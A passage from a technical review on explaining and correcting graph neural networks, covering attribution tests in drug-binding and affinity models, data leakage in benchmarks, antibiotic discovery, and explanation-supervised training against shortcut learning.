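In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues tested whether accurate models had learned why molecules bind. Nobody fully knows why molecules bind to real proteins, so they invented 16 rules, such as "binds if it contains naphthalene and no primary amine", and used each one to label real molecules from the Zinc database. To limit chance correlations, they included 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent chemical groups. They then trained two kinds of GNN on each set of labels, a graph convolution model and the message passing network of Gilmer and colleagues.

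They explained the predictions with integrated gradients, using an input with all features set to zero as the baseline. Because a model could give any output for such an empty molecule, they included it in the training data, labelled "binds" half of the time and "doesn't bind" the other half. This brought the model's output for it to a neutral 0.5.

The *model AUC* is the chance that the model ranks a random binder above a random non-binder. The *attribution AUC* is the chance that the explanation ranks an atom that belongs to the rule above one that doesn't. (For groups that the rule forbids, the ranking is reversed.) Both are 1 for a perfect result and 0.5 for guessing. These examples come from the paper's 2018 preprint, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*:

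| Rule for binding | Model AUC, graph convolution | Attribution AUC, graph convolution | Model AUC, message passing | Attribution AUC, message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| No primary amine | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The explanations matched the simplest rules almost perfectly, but they often highlighted the wrong atoms when a rule combined several groups. These errors could have come from integrated gradients rather than the models. To check, McCloskey and colleagues changed molecules where the explanations had highlighted unexpected atoms. One molecule contained the required amine, ether and phenyl groups, and the model gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. However, the explanation also highlighted atoms in other rings. When the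 researchers inserted one carbon atom between those rings and the amine, the probability fell to 0.20, although the molecule still satisfied the rule.

The researchers found at least one such mistake for every rule without a high attribution AUC, after trying only a few changes to a few molecules. Such mistakes were uncommon among small changes overall. When the researchers built test sets about 5,000 times as large by making up to two small edits to each molecule in nearly every chemically valid way, the models did only slightly worse for most rules. The explanations therefore seem to have helped the researchers find rare errors quickly, although the study didn't compare this with a chemist searching without explanations.

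They also propose a test for real data, which they tried on molecules collected for ADRB2, a human receptor protein. They hypothesised that binding requires a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. They relabelled the molecules according to this rule and trained a model, which reached a model AUC of 1.0. Its attribution AUC was only 0.11, far worse than guessing, because the explanations consistently highlighted only the amine. When the researchers altered a binder so that it broke the rule, the predicted probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

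The model got every held-out molecule right without learning the rule, so a chemist who used its explanations to work out how drugs bind would be misled even if the explanations were faithful. Because these labels were artificial, the result doesn't show what a model trained on real ADRB2 measurements would learn.

The problem also occurs in models simpler than GNNs. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) ran a similar test on models, such as logistic regression, that use a molecular "fingerprint" (a list of the fragments a molecule contains). These models were also highly accurate but had poor attribution scores, and the misplaced attributions again helped the researchers construct molecules that the models misclassified.

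### Do affinity models use the protein?

Some GNNs predict affinity from a graph of the ligand and the protein bound together, usually taken from an X-ray structure. The graph has edges within the ligand, within the protein, and between the two (interaction edges). Because these GNNs predicted affinity well, some researchers concluded that they had learned how proteins and ligands interact.

In *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023) checked this for six GNNs. They used EdgeSHAPer, which estimates a Shapley value for each edge, and counted how many of the 25 most important edges were of each kind. They repeated the analysis with GNNExplainer. The table shows the averages they report. The error is in logarithmic units, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by a factor of ten.

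| Model | Ligand edges | Protein edges | Interaction edges | Interaction edges according to GNNExplainer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.9% | 6.9% | 23.2% | 41.4% | 1.28 |
| GraphSAGE | 69.2% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 30.0% | 1.23 |
| GAT | 65.6% | 11.5% | 22.9% | 28.5% | 1.23 |
| GINE (a GIN that also uses edge features) | 62.3% | 9.7% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 1.40 |
| GIN | 59.5% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% | 1.37 |
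| GC-GNN | 44.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% | 50.7% | 1.35 |

In five of the six models, about 60 to 70 per cent of the top edges lay within the ligand. Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on memorising ligands, though not proteins. Bajorath (2024) explains in *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* that similar compounds often bind to the same or related proteins with similar strength, so a model can do well by remembering the affinities of similar ligands. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that people wrongly believed could count.

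GC-GNN relied most on interactions, and more so as affinity increased. Interaction edges made up 34 per cent of its top edges for weak binders and 52 per cent for strong ones. This is encouraging, because strong binding should depend on a good fit between ligand and protein. Applied Clinical Trials' *Research Sheds Light on How AI Predicts Compound Potency in Drug Development* reports that two of the models clearly showed this tendency. The second appears to be GIN, where the share rose from 17 to 30 per cent.

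GNNExplainer's results support this finding for GC-GNN but not for GIN, where the share of interaction edges fell slightly. For GCN, the share more than doubled with GNNExplainer, from 25 to 53 per cent, but barely changed with EdgeSHAPer. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* (2026) points out that EdgeSHAPer, unlike GNNExplainer, measures whether each edge raises or lowers the prediction. A researcher who used only one method could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which architectures learn interactions.

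The models that used interactions more weren't more accurate. GC-GNN had a larger error than GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, as we would expect if memorisation improved test scores. All six models also did best on ligands of medium affinity and much worse on weak and strong binders, which would happen if their predictions stayed close to the average.

However, the share of ligand edges alone can't prove memorisation. It depends partly on how many edges of each kind the graph contains, and a ligand's own properties, such as its size, can affect how strongly it binds. A more direct test is to delete the protein and see whether the predictions get worse.

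### Overlap between training and test data

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, looked for the cause in the data. Researchers usually train affinity models on PDBbind, a database of about 19,400 complexes (proteins with bound ligands), and test them on a benchmark called CASF. Graber and colleagues compared every test complex with every training complex. They counted two complexes as similar if they had similar protein structures, ligand structures, ligand positions in the protein, and affinities.

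They found nearly 600 such matches, involving 49 per cent of the test complexes. To see how much this overlap could help a model, they wrote a simple program that averages the affinities of the five most similar training complexes. It did about as well as some published neural networks. A version that compared only the ligands did almost as well.

They then built a cleaned training set, PDBbind CleanSplit. They first removed 4 per cent of the training complexes because these resembled a test complex or shared its ligand, with a similar affinity, and then another 7.8 per cent because these were too similar to other training complexes. The table shows the error on the 2016 version of the benchmark.

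| Method | Original training data | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the researchers' own GNN | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

On the original data, Pafnucy had the lowest error of any model tested on the full benchmark. On the cleaned data, its error was 42 per cent higher, only slightly below the simple program's. The error of GenScore, a more recent graph-based model, grew much less, to 1.362. Graber and colleagues also wanted to retrain other leading models but couldn't retrain most of them, in some cases because the developers hadn't published the code.

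GEMS did best on the cleaned data, but only after substantial changes to its architecture and the addition of features from language models trained on proteins and molecules. The most convincing evidence that cleaning the data helped comes from the 144 test complexes with no close match in the original training set. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on the original data and 1.367 when trained on the cleaned data, even though the cleaned data contained fewer examples.

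Researchers found the overlap by analysing the data, not by using an explainer. An explanation can show that a model relies on the ligand, but it covers only the input graph, so it can't show that a nearly identical complex is in the training data. The explanations published by Mastropietro and colleagues supported evidence of memorisation that other researchers had already presented. These explanations may still have helped with the repair, because Graber and colleagues cite earlier research on ligand memorisation as a reason for removing training complexes with the same ligands as the test set.

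Graber and colleagues also argue that GEMS understands protein–ligand interactions, because its predictions get much worse without the protein. But removing the protein increased the error by 0.26 on the cleaned data, only modestly more than the 0.20 increase on the original data, where they attribute much of the performance to memorisation.

This test also can't show how GEMS uses the protein. GEMS might, for example, recognise the protein's family and ignore how the ligand fits into the protein. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* (2023) makes a similar point about an earlier control that removes the protein, and argues that the only way to prove a model has learned physical interactions is to look at which parts of the input it uses. "Prove" seems too strong because explainers often disagree, but explanations would be useful here. Graber and colleagues list importance scores for individual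 atoms as a desirable improvement to GEMS, which doesn't yet provide them.

### Activity cliffs

An *activity cliff* is a pair of very similar molecules with very different activity. Suppose two molecules are identical except that one has a chlorine atom where the other has hydrogen, and the one with chlorine binds 100 times as strongly. The chlorine must be responsible for the difference, directly or through its effect on the rest of the molecule, so a good explanation of the difference should highlight the chlorine.

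Researchers can use such pairs to test explainers on real measurements instead of invented rules. *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (2026) uses an algorithm that finds the structure the molecules share and works out from it which atoms an explanation should highlight. The paper calls the result a "proxy" for the correct answer. In the example, the chlorine might work by bending the molecule into a better shape, in which case the atoms that fit the protein more closely as a result matter too.

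As with planted patterns, a faithful explanation can score badly on these benchmarks if the model has missed the effect of the chlorine. It makes more sense to score explanations only for pairs where the model predicts the difference correctly, and to report separately how often it does.

Activity cliffs also matter for training, since a model that only memorizes similar ligands will get them wrong. Graber and colleagues therefore left complexes in the training set if they closely resembled a test complex but had a different affinity. *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks* (2023) changes the training objective itself, then maps the resulting explanations onto two ligands in their binding sites.

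### Do the highlighted atoms touch the protein?

In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with experimentally determined structures. They trained models on kinases and G-protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), two protein families that many drugs target. One GIN processed the ligand and another processed the protein, so the models had no information about how the two fit together. They explained the predictions with four gradient-based methods and selected the highest-scoring half of the ligand's atoms for each method.

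The methods agreed only slightly. For kinases, on average, about 15 per cent of the atoms selected by at least one method were selected by all four. For GPCRs, the average was about 16 per cent. Random selections would give about 7 per cent. This is a weak result because the methods are closely related. Gradient SHAP, for instance, is integrated gradients averaged over several baselines.

Mahindran and colleagues then checked whether the atoms that all four methods selected were close to the protein. They treated 4 ångströms (Å), or four ten-billionths of a metre, as the usual limit for direct contact.

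| Distance from the protein | Share of ligand atoms selected by all four methods, kinases (759 structures) | Same share, GPCRs (161 structures) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 Å | 76% | 33% |
| Up to 3 Å | 15% | 15% |
| Up to 4 Å | 13% | 11% |

They conclude that the methods preferentially highlight atoms that interact with the protein. But the figure of 76 per cent probably describes few atoms, because atoms that aren't chemically bonded rarely come within 2 Å of each other unless one of them is hydrogen. The explanations leave out 87 per cent of the kinase ligands' atoms that are within 4 Å of the protein.

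The share at 4 Å is also no higher than we would expect by chance. If the atoms that all four methods selected are 15 per cent of those that at least one selected, they are at most 15 per cent of all the atoms in an average ligand. An atom within 4 Å of a kinase therefore has about the same chance of selection, 13 per cent, as an atom anywhere in the ligand.

Some individual cases look better, such as bosentan, a drug that blocks the endothelin receptor, where all seven highlighted atoms touch the protein. The highlighted atoms also tend to be near the edge of the ligand, where contact is more likely. But when several ligands bind to the same protein, their highlighted atoms aren't consistently in the same part of the binding site.

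The models have a weakness similar to that of the models Graber and colleagues retrained. Mahindran and colleagues chose their architecture using a random split, in which the same drugs and proteins appear in both training and test data. On kinase ligands with unfamiliar core structures, the correlation between predicted and measured values fell from 0.87 to 0.49. They acknowledge that the random split was not ideal and say they used it because the models did poorly on stricter splits.

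Highlighted atoms may not cause the binding even if they touch the protein. Bajorath warns against treating an explanation of a prediction as a chemical interpretation. The features that drive an accurate prediction may reflect coincidence or bias in the data, and showing that they cause a molecule's activity usually requires experiments.

### A new class of antibiotics

The best-known success of GNN explanations in drug discovery did include such experiments. Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were looking for antibiotics unlike existing ones. In Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), Wong and Collins summarise how they did it:

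1. They tested 39,312 compounds for their ability to stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can cause serious infections, and for toxicity to three types of human cell.
2. They trained GNNs on the results and used them to predict the antibiotic activity and toxicity of about 12 million other compounds.
3. They kept 3,646 compounds that had high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and other properties that make a good drug.
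4. For 380 of these, they computed "rationales", which are substructures responsible for a large share of the predicted activity.
5. They tested those compounds in the laboratory and studied two that shared a promising rationale.

To find a rationale, the researchers repeatedly removed atoms and bonds and ran the model on what was left. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (2026), they used Monte Carlo tree search for this, as SubgraphX does.

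The two compounds worked against bacteria that resist several drugs, including MRSA, a strain of *S. aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. One of them also reduced MRSA infections in two mouse experiments. These results are much stronger evidence for the model's predictions than a high benchmark score. The compounds had unfamiliar structures, so the model is unlikely to have found them just by their similarity to known antibiotics.

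The explanations' contribution is less clear. The mouse experiments show that the compound works, which supports the model's prediction. They don't show that the highlighted substructure makes it work, or that the researchers would have missed the compound by ranking candidates on predicted activity alone. In 2020, Collins' laboratory had already used a GNN to discover another antibiotic candidate, halicin, without this kind of explanation. Researchers could measure the benefit of rationales by testing one group of compounds chosen with them and another chosen only by predicted activity and the same filters.

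The rationales helped the researchers look for whole classes of antibiotics. If several promising compounds share a substructure, chemists can use it to design related molecules, which is harder to do from a list of separate candidates. The review describes this kind of explanation as an important step towards antibiotics that doctors can use. Lynn Silver, a consultant who gave Nature an outside opinion, was more cautious and said the system "may well improve the odds" compared with random screening.

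The rationales also didn't reveal how the compounds kill bacteria, because the models had no information about biological mechanisms. The researchers learned about the compounds' mechanism from further laboratory work. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, an electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria need to produce energy.

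## Can a model be corrected through its explanations?

Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer hoping that explanations would help developers find and correct a model's systematic mistakes. The most direct attempt at correction is *explanation supervision*. Developers mark which parts of each input the model should or should not use, train it on these marks along with the correct labels, and penalise it when its explanations disagree with the marks.

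### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed the version of explanation-based correction that later work on graphs builds on. One of their examples is a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthmatic patients did have lower risk in the hospital's records, because they had received better care. More records from the same hospital would have repeated the pattern, so the model needed some other source of information to learn that asthma should not lower a patient's predicted risk.

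Their method supplies this information through the loss:

$$-\sum_n \log P(y_n \mid x_n) + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient of the predicted log probabilities $\log \hat y_{nk}$, summed over the classes k. The second term therefore penalises the model for being sensitive to marked features. The third term keeps the model's weights θ small.

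Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones. Even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

To test the method, they added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did about as well on the test images as one trained on images without squares, which scored 96 per cent.

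The marks don't have to cover every example. In a simpler test, 50 marked images, or 0.2 per cent of the data, were enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included some of them. Choosing the strength λ₁ is harder, because developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, which tend to contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest making the first two terms about equal in size. When they set λ₁ much higher, the network did no better than guessing.

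### From images to graphs

GNES, short for GNN Explanation Supervision, brought the idea to graphs in 2021. *Interpretable and Interactive Representation Learning on Geometric Data* (Gao, 2022) describes a loss with three parts: the prediction error, the distance between the model's explanation and a person's marks, and a term that favours small explanations in which the two ends of an important edge have similar scores. The last term needs no marks, so it can apply to every graph, and in the experiments people had marked only 10 per cent of the samples. The data were molecules and scene graphs, in which the nodes are objects in a photograph. In one photograph, training moved the explanation from a puppy and an artificial tree to the curtains, a clock and a rug.

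Only some explainers can serve this purpose. *Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), from the same group, points out that training requires computing how each weight of the GNN affects the explanation. This is straightforward for gradients, which come directly from the network's computation. GNNExplainer runs a separate optimisation for each graph, so the error in its explanations can't be used to adjust the GNN's weights in the same way. This limitation matters because GNNExplainer was much better than the gradient methods at finding planted links in BAGEL's tests.

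The 2024 paper also extends GNES to marks that describe a whole class. It uses brain scans to predict a person's sex, age group or autism diagnosis, with marks taken from earlier research. Over five runs, the best version was 1 to 3 per cent more accurate than a GNN trained without marks. For autism, the marks were the ten connections that had contributed most to classification in an earlier study, so they may reveal more about what was useful to another model than about what causes autism.

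Implementation details can also matter. *MEGAN* (2022), which introduced the self-explainable GNN of the same name, reimplemented GNES because the original code handled only two classes and one graph at a time. One of the two reimplemented versions also replaced a function that sets negative values to zero. That function removes evidence against a class from the explanation, so training can't correct what the explanation omits.

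### How XIGL works

Marking hundreds of graphs takes a lot of an expert's time. XIGL, which Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, introduced in August 2026, tries to ask only for the most useful marks:

1. Train a GNN on a few graphs that an expert has already marked (ten in the experiments).
2. Compute the input gradients for every node in the remaining graphs.
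3. Choose a batch of these graphs to show the expert.
4. Ask the expert which nodes the model should rely on and which it should ignore.
5. Add the batch to the marked graphs, train the GNN further on all of them, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

For each graph, the loss is

$$-\log P(y \mid G) + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where $s_j$ is the input gradient of node j, summed over the classes, and $e_j$ is 1 if the expert marked the node as relevant and 0 if not. The fraction is the irrelevant nodes' share of the total squared gradient.

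The denominator stops the model from reducing the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything. Suppose an expert decides that the review model should judge t by its own score, and marks its neighbours a, b and c as irrelevant. If we apply the penalty to the average score, each of the four gradients is 0.25, and the neighbours' share is 0.75. Without the denominator, the penalty would be 0.19, and the model could cut it to 0.05 by halving all four gradients, although the neighbours would still matter as much relative to t. With the denominator, halving the gradients leaves the penalty unchanged, and it falls only if the model shifts weight from the neighbours to t.

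For step 3, Younesian and colleagues compared choosing graphs at random with three selection rules. The first picks the graphs whose labels the model is least sure of. The second picks those whose gradients are spread most evenly across the nodes, and the third picks those whose gradients are most concentrated on a few nodes. The reasoning behind the third rule is that shortcuts are easier to learn than real evidence, so if a model relies on a shortcut, its gradients will be concentrated there.

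### What XIGL achieved

The first of two datasets consists of 1,000 random graphs with coloured nodes. A graph's class depends on which of two small tree patterns it contains. In the training set, graphs of one class also have an extra purple node and graphs of the other have an extra cyan node, while the test graphs have neither. The second dataset contains handwritten digits converted into graphs, each with two coloured patches. The colour of the patches corresponds to the digit in training but is random in the test set. The table shows mean test accuracy and its standard deviation over five runs when every training graph had marks.

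| Architecture | Random graphs, no marks | Random graphs, marks | Digits, no marks | Digits, marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4 | 71.2 ± 20.7 | 26.3 ± 12.6 | 30.6 ± 2.9 |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2 | 74.2 ± 21.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 33.4 ± 1.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2 | 70.5 ± 17.8 | 31.5 ± 6.9 | 30.7 ± 1.9 |
| GAT | 50.9 ± 4.2 | 74.3 ± 18.7 | 22.6 ± 3.9 | 25.3 ± 9.4 |

Marks helped in seven of the eight cases, but the results on random graphs varied widely between runs. For GIN, two runs at 100 per cent and three at 57 would give almost exactly the reported average and spread. If the real results look like this, the repair either works completely or barely works, and a developer who trains one model can't expect the average result.

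The gain for GIN on digits is much more consistent, but it starts from an accuracy of 0.2 per cent, far below the roughly 10 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that the colours in the test almost never matched the digit, and that GIN relied on them anyway. After the repair, it still got two thirds of the digits wrong, so learning to ignore the colours evidently wasn't enough for it to learn the task.

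The setup also made the shortcuts unusually easy to learn. In the random graphs, the purple and cyan features had a value of 100, while ordinary colours had a value of 1. Younesian and colleagues didn't stop training early, a common precaution that would have limited the damage, because they wanted the shortcuts to show. The validation data also contained no working shortcut. If they used those data to choose settings such as λ, they had help that most developers lack. Anyone with such data could already see that the model was failing.

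Choosing which graphs to mark had mixed results. With fewer than 20 per cent of the training graphs marked, accuracy was often not far below the figures in the table, but the comparison is rough because the random graphs in this experiment contained up to 25 shortcut nodes instead of one. Younesian and colleagues consider the rule based on concentrated gradients the most consistent, but it beat random choice in only four of the eight combinations of dataset and architecture. The rule based on evenly spread gradients beat random choice in five, and the rule based on uncertain labels did so in two. For GIN, random choice was best on both datasets.

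No human experts took part. The researchers had constructed the shortcuts themselves, so they used the known correct answers as the marks. Younesian and colleagues argue that real users wouldn't need to know the true cause, because they could recognise an obvious shortcut and tell the model to avoid it. That is plausible for a coloured patch in the corner of a digit image, but less so for a link between two reviews.

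Nobody had to read an explanation in these experiments either. They used gradients to choose the graphs and measure the penalty, and the useful information came from the marks. A developer with the same marks could delete the purple and cyan nodes before training, but Younesian and colleagues don't compare XIGL with that approach. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deletion because human marks can be wrong, and a penalty still lets the model use a marked feature if the evidence for it is strong.

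### What if the explanation is unfaithful?

Explanation supervision assumes, as Ross and colleagues state, that changing a model's explanations will change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. If they don't, the model might learn to produce better explanations without changing its behaviour. Younesian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work.

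A penalty on input gradients can miss a feature that the model relies on. In XIGL's random graphs, for example, the "purple" feature of a node is either 0 or 100. Suppose a model's output jumps when this feature passes 50 and is flat everywhere else. The gradient is then zero at both 0 and 100, so the penalty misses the feature, although the prediction depends on it entirely. Input gradients, which Ross and colleagues call "necessarily faithful", are faithful only for very small changes to the input.

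Correcting a self-explainable GNN can also fail because the model can learn to display a better explanation without changing how it makes its prediction. Azzolin and colleagues described a model that counts red and blue nodes, then displays a violet node as its explanation if there are more blue ones. An expert could train it to display a blue node instead, but the first part of the model would still do all the counting, and the second part would learn to treat the blue node as it had treated the violet one.

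The best evidence that corrections change a model's behaviour comes from tests in which the shortcut disappears or stops working. The digits with grey squares are one example. In another, Ross and colleagues added flower measurements to breast cancer data. Accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when they removed the flower features from the test data. After they trained the network with those features marked as irrelevant, removing them made almost no difference, so the network had stopped using them.

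On graphs, *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* provides evidence on a larger scale, from 11,200 trained models, but the evidence is weaker. It uses the penalty without XIGL's denominator. The researchers sorted each dataset by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one quarter and tested on the others. For molecules, domain experts supplied the marks by naming the group of atoms that indicates each property. In the main results for GAT, correct marks improved accuracy by between 0.01 and 10.6 per cent, but each figure is the best of three test quarters. With GIN, marks made the model worse in two of four cases on one molecular dataset.

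The same study replaced the correct marks with the output of eight explainers. On mutagenicity data, most of them helped somewhat, though much less than the experts' marks, and one made results worse in two of four cases. On artificial graphs containing triangles, many had no effect. They most often highlighted three nodes in a row, a pattern that occurs almost everywhere, so the procedure marked no nodes as irrelevant and training was unchanged.

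None of these studies varied how faithful the explanations were while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could apply the same marks through two kinds of explanation, one known to be more faithful than the other, and compare the repaired models on data without the shortcut.

### Models that learn from their own explanations

Some methods use the model's own explanations instead of an expert. *SES* (2024) trains a GNN to explain its predictions, then uses the explanations as an additional training signal, and reports more accurate predictions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues train PGExplainer's explanation network jointly with a GNN for a similar reason (*Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*). But if a model relies on a shortcut, its explanations will usually highlight that shortcut, so training on them could make it rely on the shortcut more.

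*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an idea from language models, which sometimes do better when they review their own answers. The method runs a self-explainable GNN on its own explanation several times. In each round, it multiplies every edge's new score by the old one, so a score can only stay the same or fall. The basic version requires no further training, while a second version also fine-tunes the model to give consistent scores from one round to the next.

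They tested both versions on graphs that combine one of three patterns, such as a house, with one of three backgrounds, such as a tree. The pattern determines the label, but each pattern appears with its own matching background in 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the training graphs. In the test graphs, patterns and backgrounds are unrelated. The explanation score in the table is the chance, in per cent, that an edge from the pattern ranks above one from the background.

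| GSAT variant | Match in training | Accuracy: original, self-reflection, fine-tuned | Explanation score: original, self-reflection, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GIN | 50% | 52.7, 53.4, 54.1 | 78.5, 80.3, 84.4 |
| With GIN | 90% | 44.2, 44.0, 42.5 | 72.0, 80.5, 80.1 |
| With LE, another architecture | 50% | 42.6, 51.7, 54.4 | 77.3, 79.4, 81.5 |
| With LE | 90% | 41.3, 40.8, 43.5 | 72.3, 74.9, 73.8 |

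With GIN and the strongest shortcut, the explanations improved considerably, but accuracy stayed at about 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Critics of explanation supervision worry about this outcome, although the method here is different. With LE and a weaker shortcut, accuracy rose by about ten points. Perhaps the LE models had already learned something about the patterns that self-reflection could bring out, while the GIN models had learned too little.

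Repetition also favours the edges that the model already scores highly. If a background edge scores 0.9 and a pattern edge 0.5 in two successive rounds, their combined scores are 0.81 and 0.25. Accuracy tends to peak after a few rounds and then decline, and the best number of rounds depends on how strong the shortcut is, which a developer usually doesn't know.

Ross and colleagues had earlier tried the opposite approach. Their method trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains a second model that has to rely on other features. On the digits with grey squares, the second model was already as accurate as one trained without squares. Someone still has to judge which model is right for good reasons, but choosing between a few models takes much less work than marking a thousand images.

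### Adding features to the input

An explanation may also show a developer that the model lacks useful information, which the developer can then add. *ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) searches for rules that connect a node's features to the output of a GNN that looks for the largest clique, or fully linked group of nodes, in a graph. On a set of large, dense graphs, it found that nodes with few links were about 2.5 times as likely as the average node to be among those the GNN rated most promising.

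This version of the GNN used two features per node, including the number of links. When Sharman and Hassini gave it nine, the median size of the largest clique it found rose from 29.5 to 36. It found larger cliques in 28 of 34 test graphs and a smaller one in only one. The rules also changed, favouring nodes whose neighbours differ widely in their number of links. On smaller graphs from Twitter, the median didn't change.

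The improvement is real, but it didn't come from the explanations. Sharman and Hassini chose the extra features in advance because they assumed that members of large cliques would stand out on some of them. The rule about nodes with few links might well have prompted a developer to look for better features, since the GNN's training objective favours well-connected nodes. To show that explanations help, researchers would have to choose features using such rules and compare them with the same number of features chosen without the rules.

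### Repairs that do not use explanations

Developers can also remove a shortcut without explaining the model. Sometimes cleaning the training data is enough, as Graber and colleagues did for binding affinity. Other methods change how the model learns.

One approach is to train for *invariance*. It assumes that the real cause of a label predicts it equally well in every environment, such as a hospital or laboratory, while a shortcut predicts it better in some than in others. If only one of two hospitals gives asthmatic patients extra care, asthma predicts low risk only there, and a model that has to do well in both can't rely on asthma. However, according to *Generalizing Graph Neural Networks on Out-of-Distribution Graphs* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the original form of this method needs data labelled by environment, which developers often don't have.

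Fan and colleagues' alternative, StableGNN, gives training graphs different weights. It groups the nodes of each graph into clusters, then looks for weights that make the clusters statistically independent of each other. Suppose 80 of 100 graphs with a house pattern also contain a star, compared with 20 of 100 graphs without a house. If the 20 graphs with a house but no star and the 20 with a star but no house each count four times, stars are equally common in graphs with and without houses and no longer help to predict the label.

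Reweighting the data and splitting it into environments both need some exceptions to the shortcut. In XIGL's random graphs, every training graph has the extra coloured node for its class, so neither method can separate the node from the class. Marks are most valuable here, because a person can supply information that the data don't contain. Where there are plenty of exceptions, reweighting may achieve the same result without an expert's time.

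In *SCL-GNN*, Zhang and Dai (2026) try to detect shortcuts automatically and fine-tune a trained GNN to avoid them. For each node, they measure how strongly its internal state is statistically related to the model's class scores, and use Grad-CAM to measure how much the state influences those scores. They treat a strong relationship with little influence as spurious and penalise the difference between the two measures. The table compares their method with three others, using a GCN and the test data least like the training data.

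| Method | Cora | PubMed | Arxiv | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableGNN | 73.6% | 65.7% | 53.3% | 67.2% |
| EERM (invariance) | 81.1% | 74.4% | 48.4% | 72.5% |
| CANET (causal intervention) | 93.9% | 88.5% | 56.1% | 75.5% |
| SCL-GNN | 95.0% | 91.6% | 60.9% | 80.1% |

The researchers added artificial shortcuts to Cora and PubMed. The shifts in Arxiv and Products are natural. The Arxiv models trained on papers published up to 2016 and classified papers from 2019 and 2020, and the Products models trained on bestsellers and classified items that sell less well. StableGNN is at a disadvantage in these tasks because they involve classifying single nodes, and Fan and colleagues designed it for whole graphs.

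SCL-GNN leads on all four, but the table doesn't include an ordinary GCN for comparison, so it doesn't show how much each method repaired. The definition of "spurious" is also odd, because the penalty might miss a shortcut that drives the predictions, such as XIGL's purple node. Such a shortcut would be strongly related to the class scores and would also influence them strongly. The method may work mainly by removing many weak, coincidental correlations.

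Fine-tuning can be narrower still, as when a user of SliceGXQ retrained only one layer. But even a small edit to a GNN affects every node, because all nodes share the same weights. Suppose the review site fixes the error on t by raising the weight of a review's own score to one half and splitting the rest among its three neighbours. The score for t rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the model correctly classifies it as fraudulent. But the score of a fraudulent review with an innocent-looking text and three suspicious neighbours drops from 0.75 to 0.5, so the model no longer flags it.

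## Do the claims hold for text, images and program code?

A molecule already has atoms and bonds that can serve as nodes and edges. Before a GNN can process a sentence, photograph or computer program, someone has to decide what counts as a node and what counts as an edge, and that decision limits what an explanation can show.

### Building the graph

A common way to turn a sentence into a graph is to make each word a node and join grammatically related words. In "the dog chased a cat", edges link "chased" to its subject, "dog", and its object, "cat". The result is usually a tree. In Graph-SST5, a sentiment dataset that Villia and colleagues used, the average sentence has about 20 words and 19 edges, as a tree would. Deleting any edge of a tree splits it in two, so a counterfactual that deletes one grammatical link leaves a graph that no complete sentence would produce.

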